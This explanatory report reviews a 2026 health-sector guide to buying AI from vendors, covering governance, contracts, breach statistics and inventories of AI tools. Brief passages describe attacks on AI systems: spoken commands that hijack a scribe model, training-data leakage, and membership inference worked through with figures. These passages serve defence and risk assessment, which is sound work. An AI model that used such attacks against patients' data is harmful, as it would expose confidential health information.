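# The Health Sector Coordinating Council's 2026 guide to third-party AI risk in health care

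## What the guide is and whom it is for

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* is a 109-page manual for hospitals, insurers and other health care organisations that buy artificial intelligence from outside companies. The council, a US industry body, published it on 15 April 2026. The guide asks each organisation to set up a body accountable for AI, list the AI it already uses, and take every new tool through seven phases. Before picking a vendor, the organisation considers whether the problem needs AI at all. It then questions the vendor, negotiates AI-specific contract terms, tests the tool, monitors its performance and prepares for failures. Finally, the organisation retires the tool and the vendor destroys the data it held.

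Using the guide is voluntary. Most of it is material to copy and adapt. The phases take up fewer than 30 pages, while the appendices fill nearly two thirds of the document and include a form for justifying a purchase, a sample AI policy, contract language in seventeen areas, 69 questions for vendors and a twelve-module training course. The council intends the guide for security, purchasing and compliance staff as well as senior leaders, and adjusts its advice to the size of the organisation. A small or rural organisation starts with baseline requirements and a minimum set of questions, and a large one adds finer risk grading and extensive testing. The council also suggests that buyers give the guide to their vendors so that the vendors know what to expect.

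### The council and its link to government

Since 1998, US policy has treated certain industries as critical infrastructure and encouraged each to organise a council that works with government on threats. The Health Sector Coordinating Council is the council for health care, and its federal partner is the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The council's Cybersecurity Working Group produced the guide. According to the council's press release for the guide, *Health Sector Publishes Guide for Third-Party A.I. Cybersecurity* (2026), the group has more than 480 member organisations, including hospitals, insurers, drug and device companies, health technology firms and public agencies.

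The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Cybersecurity Working Group Charter and Bylaws* (2026), revised that July, sets out how the group produces a document. A task group approves its own draft, and the full voting membership then approves it by consensus or, failing that, by a vote. Members pay no dues, and Health-ISAC, an organisation through which health companies share information about cyber threats, pays for the executive director's office. Consultants and vendors outside the voting categories may join only as non-voting advisers, and their number may not exceed 15% of the voting industry members. The cap does not apply to makers of health information technology or regulated medical devices, who vote as full members.

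The formal link to government has been less steady than the press release's phrase "government-recognized" suggests. From 2006, the federal Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) gave companies and agencies a legal way to discuss security outside the usual open-meeting rules. Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, abolished it in March 2025. *ANCHOR-CI Framework Strengthens Partnerships and Information Sharing to Secure Critical Infrastructure*, by Steve Alder in The HIPAA Journal, reports that there was then no formal framework for more than a year. The guide came out during that gap. HHS remained the responsible department throughout, under a statute that Congress had passed for the 2021 fiscal year.

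Its replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), dates from July 2026. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, runs it for two years unless the secretary of homeland security extends the term. Industry councils used to choose their own members and leaders. Kelly Rae Murray, a former CISA official, explained in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* that CISA must now approve the councils, their members and their leaders.

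ANCHOR-CI keeps CIPAC's exemption from open-meeting law but drops its liability protection, which let executives discuss incidents in a group without antitrust or regulatory exposure. This may explain why the HIPAA Journal reported both that ANCHOR-CI keeps CIPAC's protections and that it drops one of them. In Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, Errol Weiss, the organization's security chief, complained about the missing legal protection.

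The council's revised charter already places it under ANCHOR-CI, but CISA was still setting up that structure on 10 September 2026, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026). The council's working relationship with HHS looks firmer than its formal status. In October, *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (ASPR, 2026), a post by the HHS office for emergency preparedness, described the council as the office's channel to the sector and recommended the guide as "a practical starting point". The post uses "Super Intelligence" where the council uses "AI". Neither the charter nor the post records CISA's approval of the council.

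### From task group to guide

The council formed its AI Cybersecurity Task Group in October 2024, with 115 health care organisations, and divided the work into five streams. One covered education and shared vocabulary, one detecting and responding to cyber incidents, one governance within organisations, and one the secure design of medical devices. The fifth covered AI from third-party vendors and their supply chains.

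A year later, the task group set out its plans in the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Artificial Intelligence 2026 Guidance Previews* (2025), dated 11 November. The previews gave each stream a page and scheduled the finished documents for release one after another between January and the end of March 2026. For the third-party stream, the council announced model contract clauses, standard procedures for vetting vendors, and planning for the end of a product's life. The guide includes all three and appeared about two weeks after the scheduled period ended. A companion guide on governance followed in May. The third-party guide's reference list dates both guides to 2025, apparently a holdover from an earlier schedule. It lists eighteen primary authors from hospitals, insurers and device makers, and from firms that sell security and compliance services to these organizations.

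On the same day, the Health Sector Coordinating Council issued its *AI Cyber Glossary* (2026), a list of terms, many with both a plain and a technical definition, which it intends to keep updating. The glossary has a practical purpose, because a hospital may not get what it thought it bought if its lawyers, doctors and engineers mean different things by a word in a contract. For example, the glossary separates data drift, a change in the data coming in, from concept drift, a change in the right answer for the same data, as when a new clinical guideline recommends a different treatment for the same patient. A vendor that promised to monitor only the incoming data could keep its promise and still miss concept drift.

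The council recommends consistency, but its guide defines AI in two slightly different ways. In the glossary's technical definition, an AI system can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". The definition in the sample policy opens with only predictions and recommendations. An organisation that adopts both texts should settle on one wording. The wording that includes "decisions" is safer, because a policy most needs to cover tools that make decisions on their own.

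### What the guide covers

The guide applies to AI products, medical devices and services from outside vendors, whether an organisation is still buying them or already uses them. It covers clinical software that reads scans, predicts patient outcomes or advises on treatment, and "ambient" tools that listen to a consultation and draft the note. It also covers AI for administrative tasks such as billing, scheduling and fraud detection, analytic tools such as platforms that study the health of whole populations, and AI embedded in other products, such as electronic records systems, email filters and network monitors. The guide applies whether or not the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has authority over a product.

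The council leaves out three kinds of AI:

- applications that the organisation develops itself, which need a separate governance framework
- AI that individual staff use solely for personal productivity, which falls under the organisation's acceptable-use policy
- research-only AI that touches neither live systems nor patient data

These limits on scope can be hard to apply. Suppose a hospital's own programmers build a tool that drafts discharge letters by sending patient notes to a commercial language model. Read literally, the guide does not apply, because the hospital developed the application. But the model comes from an outside supplier that receives patient data and can withdraw the model when it chooses. The council warns at length about the danger of withdrawal for purchased products. The exclusion is better read as covering the hospital's own code and not the commercial model, but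 the wording is ambiguous.

The boundary of personal productivity is also unclear. The council's examples of low-impact AI are word prediction, email autocomplete and meeting schedulers, which all sound like personal productivity tools. The difference presumably depends on who adopts the tool. A scheduling assistant that the hospital licenses for its whole staff comes with a vendor and a contract and belongs in the process, while one that a manager installs for her own diary does not. If a nurse pastes a patient's record into a free chatbot, that is shadow AI, meaning AI used without the organisation's approval, and the sample policy calls for periodic searches to find it.

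The guide excludes research only if the AI has no contact with patient data or live systems. A team that tests a prediction model on identifiable patient records is therefore within the guide's scope, even if no doctor ever sees the output.

### The seven phases

The council numbers the phases from 0 to 6.

- Phase 0, justification: define the problem, ask whether it needs AI, and rate how much harm a failure could do.
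- Phase 1, vendor evaluation: examine the vendor's finances and security, then its training data, models and suppliers.
- Phase 2, contract: agree terms on data use, updates, performance, incidents and the end of the relationship.
- Phase 3, implementation: look for ways to attack the tool, test it, train its users and introduce it in stages.
- Phase 4, monitoring: track accuracy, bias and security, and check the tool again after every update.
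- Phase 5, incident response: contain a failure or attack, restore a version known to work, and correct the cause.
- Phase 6, end of life: replace or retire the tool, recover the data and have the vendor's copies destroyed.

The phases depend on one another, and tools already in use enter the process late. An organisation can retire a tool in an orderly way in Phase 6 only if it secured enough notice in Phase 2, and the council recommends at least 12 to 18 months. The council wants organisations to evaluate tools already in use retroactively against Phase 1. The depth of that evaluation depends on the harm rating from Phase 0, which a tool that arrived through a software update never received, so organisations need to rate older tools before evaluating them.

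### Patient data and the contracts that cover it

Much of the contract work is based on the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US law on health data privacy. HIPAA protects health information that can identify a patient, called protected health information (PHI). It imposes duties on "covered entities", chiefly care providers and health insurers, and on their "business associates", the outside companies that handle PHI for them. The law requires a contract between the two, called a business associate agreement (BAA).

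When a clinic uses a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, the recording is protected health information (PHI), so the vendor is a business associate and the clinic needs a business associate agreement (BAA) with it. If the vendor passes the transcript to another company's language model, that company also handles PHI and is a fourth party, meaning a supplier to the clinic's supplier. The council advises the clinic to make sure BAAs cover everyone in the chain who handles PHI. The clinic needs no BAA for a program that predicts how many gloves to order from stock records alone.

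In its sample policy, the council sets a broader standard, calling a BAA crucial when AI tools are used, "or could be used, with patient data". By that standard, a hospital that licenses a general chatbot for its office staff should get a BAA even if nobody plans to type in a patient's name. This caution is sensible because staff will sooner or later do so. But it also means more negotiations with vendors, and the council lists vendors' refusal to sign a hospital's BAA among the problems that prompted the guide.

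### The frameworks underneath

For ordinary vendor checks, the guide builds on the council's earlier supply-chain guide, *Health Industry Cybersecurity Practices for Supply Chain Risk Management* (HIC-SCRiM). HIC-SCRiM supplies the questions that a careful buyer would ask any software company, about financial stability, security certificates, insurance, where the data is stored and what other customers think. The new guide adds questions specific to AI, such as where the training data came from and whether the model works equally well for different groups of patients.

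The other main source is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, published in 2023. The council ties its advice on testing to the part of the framework called Measure. Before purchase, this means documenting what the system is for and what could go wrong. Once the system is running, it means evaluating whether the system is trustworthy, tracking known risks and checking that the measurements are useful. The council turns these general aims into a list of documents that a buyer can demand from a vendor: a description of the system, test plans and results, performance thresholds and a version history.

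This borrowing means more work for the smallest organisations. The council describes its process as an enhancement to an organisation's existing vendor checks and "not a replacement". A large hospital group with a vendor-risk department can add the AI questions to the checks it already does. A rural clinic without one also has to set up the ordinary checks, and it needs the older guide for those.

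## The risks the guide identifies in AI bought from vendors

The guide's executive summary lists five risks of buying AI from vendors: hidden components in layered supply chains, vendor claims that are hard to verify, vendors that shift risk onto their customers, incomplete inventories combined with AI-specific risks that vendors do not report, and the speed at which AI changes. The summary gives each risk only a few lines and does not explain how it could harm a patient or a hospital.

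### One consultation and four organisations

In a hypothetical example, a 300-bed hospital buys an ambient scribe to draft clinical notes from recorded consultations. The council's examples of AI for medical records include such products as Heidi, Abridge, DAX and Freed. The scribe's vendor rents servers from a cloud host and pays a model developer to use a large language model. The hospital has a contract with the vendor but not with the cloud host or the model developer, which are its fourth parties.

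A man sees a doctor about chest pain and mentions on his way out that he has started drinking again. The table shows what happens to the recording of the visit.

| Step | What happens | What the hospital can see | What it cannot see for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | An app on the doctor's phone records the conversation | Who used the app, when and for which patient | Whether the app keeps a copy of the audio |
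| Transcription | The vendor's software, running at the cloud host, turns the speech into text | Encrypted traffic leaving for the vendor | Where the servers are, how long they hold the audio and text, and who can open the files |
| Drafting | The vendor adds instructions and sends the text to the model developer, whose model writes a draft | Nothing | Which model did the work, whether the developer keeps the text, and whether it has a BAA with the vendor |
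| Review | The draft reaches the records system, and the doctor corrects and signs it | The draft and the corrections | The vendor's instructions to the model, and whether they have changed since last week |
| Afterwards | The vendor may keep recordings and corrections to improve its product | What the contract allows | Whether the vendor and its suppliers obey the contract |

The hospital knows only what the vendor chooses to disclose about what happens between the upload and the draft. The recording also holds more than the medical record. The doctor may leave the remark about drinking out of the note, but it remains in the audio, the transcript and perhaps the model developer's logs. The council warns that tools of this kind face leaks of sensitive conversations, spoken commands that hijack the model, and unauthorised pooling of data. A vendor that ran its own model on its own servers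 would have two fewer companies in its supply chain.

### Hidden components and shared suppliers

The council traces poor visibility to subcontractors, offshore development and open-source components. Hidden components can do harm when something fails. Suppose a thief copies the model developer's logs, and the developer warns its customers, including the scribe vendor. Until the vendor passes the warning on, the hospital does not know that its patients' conversations may be in the stolen files, so it keeps sending new conversations.

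Different vendors can also share a hidden supplier. The hospital may believe that it has spread its risk by buying a scribe, a billing assistant and a patient chatbot from three vendors. If all three use the same model developer, an outage at that developer stops all three products.

The best-known case of dependence on one supplier in US health care is Change Healthcare, and it did not involve AI. The company, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, carried claims and payments between care providers and insurers. In February 2024 criminals attacked it with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment. The company took its systems offline, and hospitals and pharmacies across the country struggled for weeks to bill. Some of them had never bought anything from Change and were connected to it only through an insurer or a billing company. The attackers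 also stole data. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2025 Data Breach Report* (2026), the company said in its final notification, twenty months after the attack, that 192.7 million people were affected.

For the example hospital, the lesson applies more to the model developer than to the scribe vendor, because the hospital could switch scribes within months, but the new one might depend on the same model.

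### How often breaches involve vendors

Ignatovski (2026), in *Who Holds the Risk?*, analysed all 6,612 health data breaches in the federal government's public breach database from October 2009 to December 2025. Business associates, the vendors that handle protected health information (PHI), were involved in 29.5% of them. Their share rose from 22.1% in 2009–2013 to 36.6% in 2020–2025. Vendor breaches also tend to be larger, because one vendor holds data for many clients. These breaches accounted for 44.8% of the people affected, and 12.4% of vendor breaches affected at least 100,000 people, compared with 8.2% of other breaches.

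The share of large breaches involving business associates has since risen further, to 43% in the first half of 2026, according to an analysis by The HIPAA Journal that Rosanes (2026) reports in *Vendors caused most of June's biggest health data breaches*. The largest breach that TechTarget (2026) found in that year's filings up to early June was at TriZetto Provider Solutions, a billing company, and affected 3.4 million people. In August another billing software company, Unlimited Technology Systems, reported a breach affecting nearly 3.8 million people.

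These percentages measure business associates' involvement in breaches. Ignatovski counted a breach if a business associate reported it or if the report flagged one as involved, so the figures do not establish that 43% of breaches began at vendors. The percentages also depend on who files the reports. When a vendor with forty hospital clients loses data, it may file one report for all of them, or each hospital may file its own. A change in reporting practice could therefore change the percentage without any change in security.

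Still, the rise is large and has lasted for years, and individual cases show that a hospital's own defences can't always protect its patients' data when a vendor is breached. The Indiana Executive Council on Cybersecurity's *IECC Annual Cybersecurity Healthcare Report* (2026) describes a breach at the records company Oracle Health that exposed the data of 263,000 patients of Union Health System in Terre Haute, although nobody had hacked Union itself.

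The statistics cover vendors of every kind, from billing firms to cloud hosts, so they cannot show whether AI vendors are riskier than the rest. Xsolis, an AI vendor that helps hospitals and insurers judge whether care is necessary, lost about 1.4 million records in 2026 after an employee fell for a phishing email. The same kind of email would work equally well on a company with no AI. The scribe certainly adds another set of companies that hold the hospital's data, and it creates recordings that did not exist before.

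### Claims the hospital cannot check

The council's second risk covers claims that the vendor's systems are secure, that the vendor handles data as promised, and that the model has integrity. Integrity here means roughly that the model in use is the one the vendor tested and that nobody has tampered with it.

A hospital can check some of a vendor's claims more easily than others. If the vendor promises that its AI scribe writes accurate notes, the hospital can try the scribe on a few hundred of its own consultations and compare the drafts with the recordings. It cannot test a promise to delete all audio after 30 days in the same way, because it cannot see from outside whether the vendor has deleted a file. An auditor's certificate can confirm that the vendor's security controls worked over a given period, but it usually contains little about how well the scribe works in a noisy ward or what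 the model developer does with the text.

The accuracy claim shows how a patient could be harmed. Suppose the vendor measured its error rate in quiet rooms with fluent English speakers. In the hospital's emergency department, the scribe records "fifty milligrams" when the patient said "fifteen". A tired doctor signs the note, and the next doctor prescribes from it. The vendor may have reported its error rate honestly, but it didn't measure the scribe's accuracy in that emergency department.

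The council's third risk is contracts, which determine who pays for such failures. A vendor that caps its liability at one year's fees leaves the hospital with most of the cost of a big breach, and has less reason to spend money preventing one. Signing a BAA does not free the hospital of responsibility either, because, as Rosanes explains, a health care organisation can be liable for a vendor's HIPAA violations if it knew of a pattern of them, or should have known with reasonable diligence.

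### Missing from the inventory

A hospital can question a vendor only about AI it knows it has. The council observes that many organisations discover AI that arrived in a software update and was never reviewed. *Healthcare firms fail to monitor AI tools* (Geller, 2026) reported in November that security teams lack the capacity to monitor all the new technology, and linked shadow AI to breaches.

Suppose the example hospital learns of a data theft at the model developer and switches off its scribe, but nobody remembers that its video-call software has since added a transcription feature. If that feature sends remote consultations to the same developer, the hospital will keep putting more data at risk while believing it has stopped.

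The council groups this risk with three dangers that it says vendors do not report: training data leakage, adversarial inference and the misuse of synthetic data. It does not explain these dangers or give figures on how often vendors fail to report them.

**Training data leakage** occurs when a model outputs text from its training data. A language model learns by predicting the next word, and it may memorize a passage that is distinctive or appears many times in the data. A user who types something close to the passage's opening may then get the rest. If the scribe vendor trains a model on old transcripts, and one of them describes a mayor with a rare disease, a doctor at another hospital who sees a similar patient could find details of the mayor's case in the draft note.

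A model does not permanently learn from the text it processes unless someone uses that text for training, so the drafting step in the table does not create this risk by itself. If someone does train on the text, deleting the original file is not enough, because traces of it may survive in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The council therefore advises hospitals to have vendors destroy both the hospitals' data and any models that contain it.

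**Adversarial inference** means working out facts about people from a model's behaviour. In one form, membership inference, an attacker who already has a person's record, or something close to it, tries to find out whether the developer used it in training. Models tend to make smaller errors on examples from their training data, so the attacker measures how well the model predicts the record and compares the result with results for similar records that the developer did not use. An unusually good prediction suggests that the record was in the training data.

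In a hypothetical example of such a test, a vendor trains a model on the records of 10,000 addiction clinic patients, and an attacker holds records on 100,000 local people, including all of those patients. The test correctly flags 60% of the patients and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, for 6,000 correct flags and 4,500 false ones. A flagged person therefore has a 57% chance of being an addiction clinic patient, up from 10% before the test. If the test wrongly flagged only 1% of the others, the chance would be 87%.

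Membership in the training data is sensitive in this example because it reveals which clinic the person visited. If the scribe vendor had trained its model on visits to hundreds of general hospitals, membership would reveal only that someone had once seen a doctor. In a related attack, model inversion, the attacker queries the model repeatedly and uses its answers to reconstruct features of the training data, without needing to have the record.

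**Synthetic data** consists of artificial records that imitate real ones. Developers use it to train and test models without exposing patients' information. However, a generator trained on real patients' records may reproduce some of them almost exactly, and a vendor that believes the file contains no real patients may share it freely. Synthetic data may also leave out the difficulties of real consultations. An AI scribe will look better than it is if it is tested on conversations without interruptions, mumbling or relatives who join in. The council advises buyers to ask how a vendor generates such data and how it checks that no real patient's information remains.

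How long the scribe vendor keeps transcripts probably matters more to this hospital than how well the vendor's model resists inference attacks. A thief who copies the stored transcripts gets whole conversations with names attached, while an attacker who probes the model gets fragments or a probability. In Ignatovski's data, 66% of the breaches that involved business associates were hacking or similar incidents, and 58% affected network servers. Leaks through a model's answers could be missing from these figures because they could go unnoticed.

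### The speed of change

The fifth risk the council identifies is that AI infrastructure, algorithms and models change faster than organisations can learn about them. It calls the attack surface "exponentially complex", a description that is hard to measure or act on. A more concrete problem is that evidence goes out of date.

Suppose a hospital tests an AI scribe in March and is satisfied. In May the vendor switches to a newer model that writes better prose but tends to leave out negative findings, such as "no pain on exertion." A cardiologist who later reads one of the notes cannot tell whether the doctor asked about it. The hospital's March test results don't cover the new model. The vendor may not have wanted the change either, since model developers retire old models on their own schedule.

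### What the list leaves out

The five risks mostly concern what a buyer can know and control. The list omits biased output, mistakes and doctors who stop checking the AI's drafts, although the council covers these in the later phases. The larger omission is attackers' use of AI, which the council mentions only in passing, though it writes at length about attacks on AI systems.

Suppose criminals use an AI model to search the scribe vendor's server software for flaws. The model finds one, and the criminals copy a year of recordings before the vendor can install a fix. The scribe works correctly throughout, and the hospital would not have learned of the danger by asking about bias or the origin of the training data. Patching faster or keeping less audio would have helped.

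The omission is partly due to timing, as the guide came out before Anthropic released its Mythos-class models to the public on 9 June 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *8 health system leaders to craft frontier AI cybersecurity playbooks*. By October, ASPR, the HHS emergency preparedness office, was warning that attackers were already adapting to the spread of AI in health care. In December, *AI is on both sides of the firewall* (Lewis, 2026) treated hospitals' data risks and AI intrusions as parts of one problem.

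*CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit that writes standards for AI in health care, formed a work group on these risks on 12 August. Its nearly 100 members come from health systems, insurers and industry. They meet every two weeks and planned to publish a defensive playbook, an offensive playbook and a risk assessment tool by the end of 2026. CHAI argues that the most advanced models cut the time an attack takes from days to minutes and let criminals steal patient data and run ransomware on an industrial scale, but also create new opportunities for defenders. Randy Arvay, security chief at Duke Health and one of the group's leaders, thinks the attackers are ahead for now, saying in DHI's *CHAI launches work group to write healthcare cybersecurity playbooks* (2026) that AI "has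 enabled the wrong side of the attack surface".

CHAI lacks the council's standing in Washington. Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of HHS, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* that the department did not support CHAI and stressed that the coalition had no regulatory authority. The council plans further documents. The guide's reference list includes a playbook on AI cyber operations and defence, and in its *HSCC Cyber Working Group Q2 2026 Report* (2026), the council promised two more AI publications for the third quarter, on protecting clinical workflows and on resilience.

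Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, told DHI that guidance useful only to leading academic centres and wealthy city hospitals would be a failure. As an example of what the defensive playbook might cover, he described an AI agent that responds to intrusions within milliseconds, partly or wholly on its own. A 300-bed hospital is unlikely to build such an agent and would instead buy one from a vendor. Under the guide, the agent would go through the same seven phases as the scribe.

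## Assigning responsibility and finding the AI already in use

The Health Sector Coordinating Council advises organisations to set up a governing body for AI before they inventory the AI they already use. This order makes sense because a list of unreviewed tools is of little use if nobody has the authority to switch one off.

The council's model policy requires a governing body but leaves its membership, approval criteria and rating system open. A hospital that wants more detail has to turn to the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026). The cover of this governance guide gives the date as May, but the council released it on 1 June, for use alongside the April guide, according to the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026). Its advice depends on the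 number of beds:

- Under 200 beds, an existing committee, such as the one for quality and patient safety, takes on AI, and a part-time liaison coordinates the work.
- From 200 to 500 beds, a standing subcommittee with clinical, security, privacy and legal members reviews proposals and passes the riskiest ones upwards.
- Above 500 beds, a dedicated committee has its own charter and reports directly to the board.

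The 300-bed hospital with the ambient scribe would therefore form a subcommittee.

### The model policy

Under the council's model policy, embedded AI stays switched off until the governing body has reviewed it. Staff must review AI output before using it, and clinicians must check and sign any medical record written with the help of AI. Nobody may put patient data, internal documents or passwords into public AI tools. Anyone who requests a contract must state whether the product contains AI. If it does, the security, IT and compliance departments must all approve it before the purchase.

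Some of these rules cause trouble if a hospital copies them word for word. If its records system has run a sepsis warning model for three years without any committee reviewing it, the policy's literal wording requires IT to turn the model off the day the policy takes effect, even though nurses may rely on its alerts. But the council also asks for retroactive evaluation of tools in use, which suggests that they keep running during the review. It would be safer to apply the rule only to new features and set a deadline for reviewing existing ones, starting with the riskiest.

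The rule on reviewing output suits a draft letter, and the policy even mentions correcting grammar. It can't work for two of the guide's examples of AI, an email filter that sorts thousands of messages a day and an insulin pump that adjusts the dose every few minutes. People can check samples of such tools' output and respond to alarms, but they cannot approve each output.

The policy bans public tools but defines them too broadly, as any tool outside the organisation's secure IT environment. The scribe runs at a cloud host, so no doctor may use it, even if the vendor has signed a BAA. The council evidently did not intend this, because another clause allows patient data in AI tools with the privacy officer's permission and the right agreements. A hospital could instead define a public tool as one it has not approved for patient data.

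### The responsibility matrix

The council assigns the work in a RACI matrix, a table that lists four roles for each activity. Those responsible do the work, the person accountable answers for its completion, those consulted give advice, and those informed receive updates. Usually only one person is accountable for each activity, because two people might each assume the other is handling it.

Of the matrix's 36 rows, 21 follow this convention. Thirteen name two accountable officers, and the row on threat modelling names three accountable parties. The remaining row names the "CIO/CISO", which could mean the chief information officer, the chief information security officer or both.

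Four of the five rows on incident response name two officers, although there is least time to settle disagreements during an incident. If an update made the scribe omit allergies from its notes, the chief information officer might want to roll back to the previous version. The head of the emergency department, the tool's business owner, might object because that version crashed several times a shift. The matrix makes both accountable for rollback, so neither can overrule the other.

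The governance guide has a procedure for conflicts between clinical benefit and security. Patient safety comes first, and an unmitigated security risk that could endanger patients disqualifies a tool whatever its benefits. For lesser risks, the committee records why it accepts them and sets a deadline for fixing them. The security chief, the medical chief and the privacy officer can each take a dispute to senior executives. This procedure would help a committee that meets monthly more than it would help two managers who need to settle an urgent dispute overnight.

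A hospital could choose one accountable officer for each row and move the other to the "consulted" column. To keep two, it could divide the work by subject. The governance guide does this for the first response to an incident, making the security chief accountable for security and the medical chief accountable for clinical safety, but about a third of the 44 rows in that guide's matrix still name more than one accountable party.

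The threat-modelling row has a more serious flaw. Threat modelling means working out in advance how someone could attack a system. The April matrix makes the vendor responsible for it, and the hospital's security chief only receives updates. But in Phase 3 the council tells the buyer to do it, by examining each point where the AI connects to the buyer's systems.

Phase 3 is right. The scribe vendor knows its software, but it doesn't know who at the hospital can edit a draft note or which other systems read it. It also has little incentive to look hard for reasons to delay its sale. The governance guide assigns the task to the buyer's security team and data scientists, with the security chief accountable, and hospitals should use that version.

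### Finding the AI already in use

Two recent surveys suggest that many organisations would find AI tools they had not approved. *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 70% of 151 health care leaders had discovered an AI-built tool handling patient data without the IT department's knowledge. *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026) describes a survey by Imprivata in which nearly three-quarters of organisations deployed AI tools or agents without formal IT approval at least sometimes. Imprivata sells security products, and "at least sometimes" could cover a single lapse, so the second figure is weak evidence of how much unapproved AI a typical hospital has.

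The council suggests several ways to find AI already in use. Most involve checking for technical traces, such as queries to the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses.

| Method | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Calls from hospital computers to known AI services, and large downloads that may be models | AI that a vendor runs or calls from its own servers, and phones on a mobile network |
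| DNS queries | Computers that look up the addresses of AI services | What the user sent, and AI behind a vendor's ordinary address |
| Heavy processor use | Large models running on the hospital's own machines | Small models and everything in the cloud |
| Software lists | Programs that contain known AI components | Features inside a larger product, and tools that run in a browser |
| The FDA's device list | Medical devices with AI that the agency has authorised | Scribes, chatbots, billing tools and other software that the FDA does not regulate |
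| Past exceptions | AI that someone once asked permission to use | AI that nobody asked about |

The technical searches also raise false alarms. The council recommends looking for Amazon's cloud software kit, for example, but many programs use that kit only to store files. A processor may be busy because someone is editing video. A DNS query for TensorFlow, a popular toolkit for building models, may mean only that someone read its website. That search can also miss AI in use, because a finished TensorFlow model can run for years without making such a query.

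The council expects these methods together to produce a "relatively complete inventory". That is too optimistic. Suppose the example hospital has six AI tools it has not recorded:

- stroke-detection software in the radiology department
- a chatbot that clerks use in a browser
- a prediction model that an analyst runs on a hospital server
- the transcription feature that arrived in an update to the video-call software
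- the sepsis model inside the records system
- a chatbot on a nurse's own phone

The FDA's list should reveal the stroke software, network traffic should reveal the clerks' chatbot, and the software list or high processor use should reveal the analyst's model. These checks could easily miss the other three. The transcription runs in the vendor's cloud, and the traffic goes to the same address as before the update. The software list shows the records system but not the sepsis model inside it, and the phone never connects to the hospital's network.

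AI inside records systems is common. *Are hospitals actually using AI?*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 80% of hospitals used models from their records vendor. This presumably means 80% of those with predictive AI, since only 71% of all hospitals had any.

The best way to find such features is to ask people. The governance guide adds interviews with department heads and warns that an organisation may be unable to detect embedded AI on its own. It also cautions that the FDA's list of over 1,000 devices may be incomplete. A hospital could write to every software vendor and ask which features use AI, whether they are switched on and whose models they use. With 200 vendors and 15 minutes of staff time for each, this would take 50 hours, assuming the vendors answer promptly. The answers would go out of date with the next updates, so staff would also need to keep reading the release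 notes.

The council mentions blocking cloud AI services by default as a way to limit shadow AI. This would stop the clerks from using their chatbot on the hospital's systems, but they might turn to their phones, where the hospital cannot monitor its use. Blocking probably works better if the hospital also offers an approved tool for the same job.

### What an inventory entry should record

The council wants each entry to record what the tool is for, who may use it, which systems it connects to, how data flows through it and how it is configured. The entry should also name a business owner, a technical owner and a vendor contact, and include the risk assessment and the procedure for changes. Entries for AI agents, which can act on their own, should also cover the agents' identities, permissions and normal behaviour. The governance guide adds the types of data, the risk rating, the date of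 the last assessment and the laws that apply. For agents, it also includes whether their actions are reversible and how quickly a person can stop them.

The entry for the scribe might name the head of the emergency department as business owner and limit the tool to drafting notes that a doctor signs. It would record that audio goes to the vendor and that drafts come back to the records system. It would also list the settings that IT chose, such as automatic deletion of audio after 30 days. If an update resets that setting, IT can check the entry for the correct value.

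Neither list includes the company that developed the underlying model. Without that field, a hospital that hears of a breach at a model developer can't look up which of its own tools are affected. The governance guide also asks for quarterly board reports on how many clinical tools depend on the same model or vendor, and the hospital can't produce these from the listed fields alone. The entry should therefore name the model developer and the model version. It should also state whether the hospital can switch the AI off without losing the rest of the product.

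The hospital also needs to decide who keeps the inventory, because the model policy gives the job to the IT applications department and the matrix gives it to IT asset management.

### Training time

The council's training course has twelve modules of 45 to 120 minutes, which total 16 hours and 15 minutes. Few people need to take them all. Everyone takes the first three, which total 3 hours and 15 minutes, and then the modules for their role.

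| Role | Added modules | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and executives | 4, 11 | 5 h 15 min |
| Procurement and legal | 5, 6, 7 | 7 h 45 min |
| Technical and security | 8, 9, 10 | 8 h 15 min |
| Clinical and business owners | 4, 8, 12 | 7 h 45 min |

Suppose the example hospital trains 25 people: four executives, three procurement and legal staff, eight technical staff, and ten clinicians and business owners. The role-based paths take about 188 hours of staff time, compared with 406 if everyone attends everything. Neither total includes the reading, quizzes, exercises and final project that the council requires for a certificate.

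The course checklist assigns the modules differently. It gives business owners modules 4, 8, 9 and 11, which brings their total to 8 hours and 45 minutes. It also recommends module 12 for everyone, which adds an hour and a half. The three-day timetable is uneven, with less than five hours of teaching on each of the first two days and seven and a half on the third, not counting breaks. The third day covers monitoring and incident response, so a hospital would do better to move a module or two to an earlier day.

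### How many hospitals use and evaluate AI

The most detailed national figures come from an annual American Hospital Association survey. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses two rounds of it for ASTP, the HHS office for health technology policy. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI integrated with their records system, up from 66% in 2023. Such AI estimates, for example, which patients are likely to be readmitted soon after discharge.

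Most of these hospitals reported checking their tools. In 2024, 82% evaluated predictive AI for accuracy, 74% checked it for bias, and 79% evaluated or monitored it after introducing it, according to Healthcare Dive. An earlier study of the 2023 survey, which MedTech Dive covered, found that only 61% of hospitals with predictive models evaluated them, and the researchers wanted more hospitals to use their own data. The two studies may have counted evaluations differently, so the improvement could be smaller than it looks.

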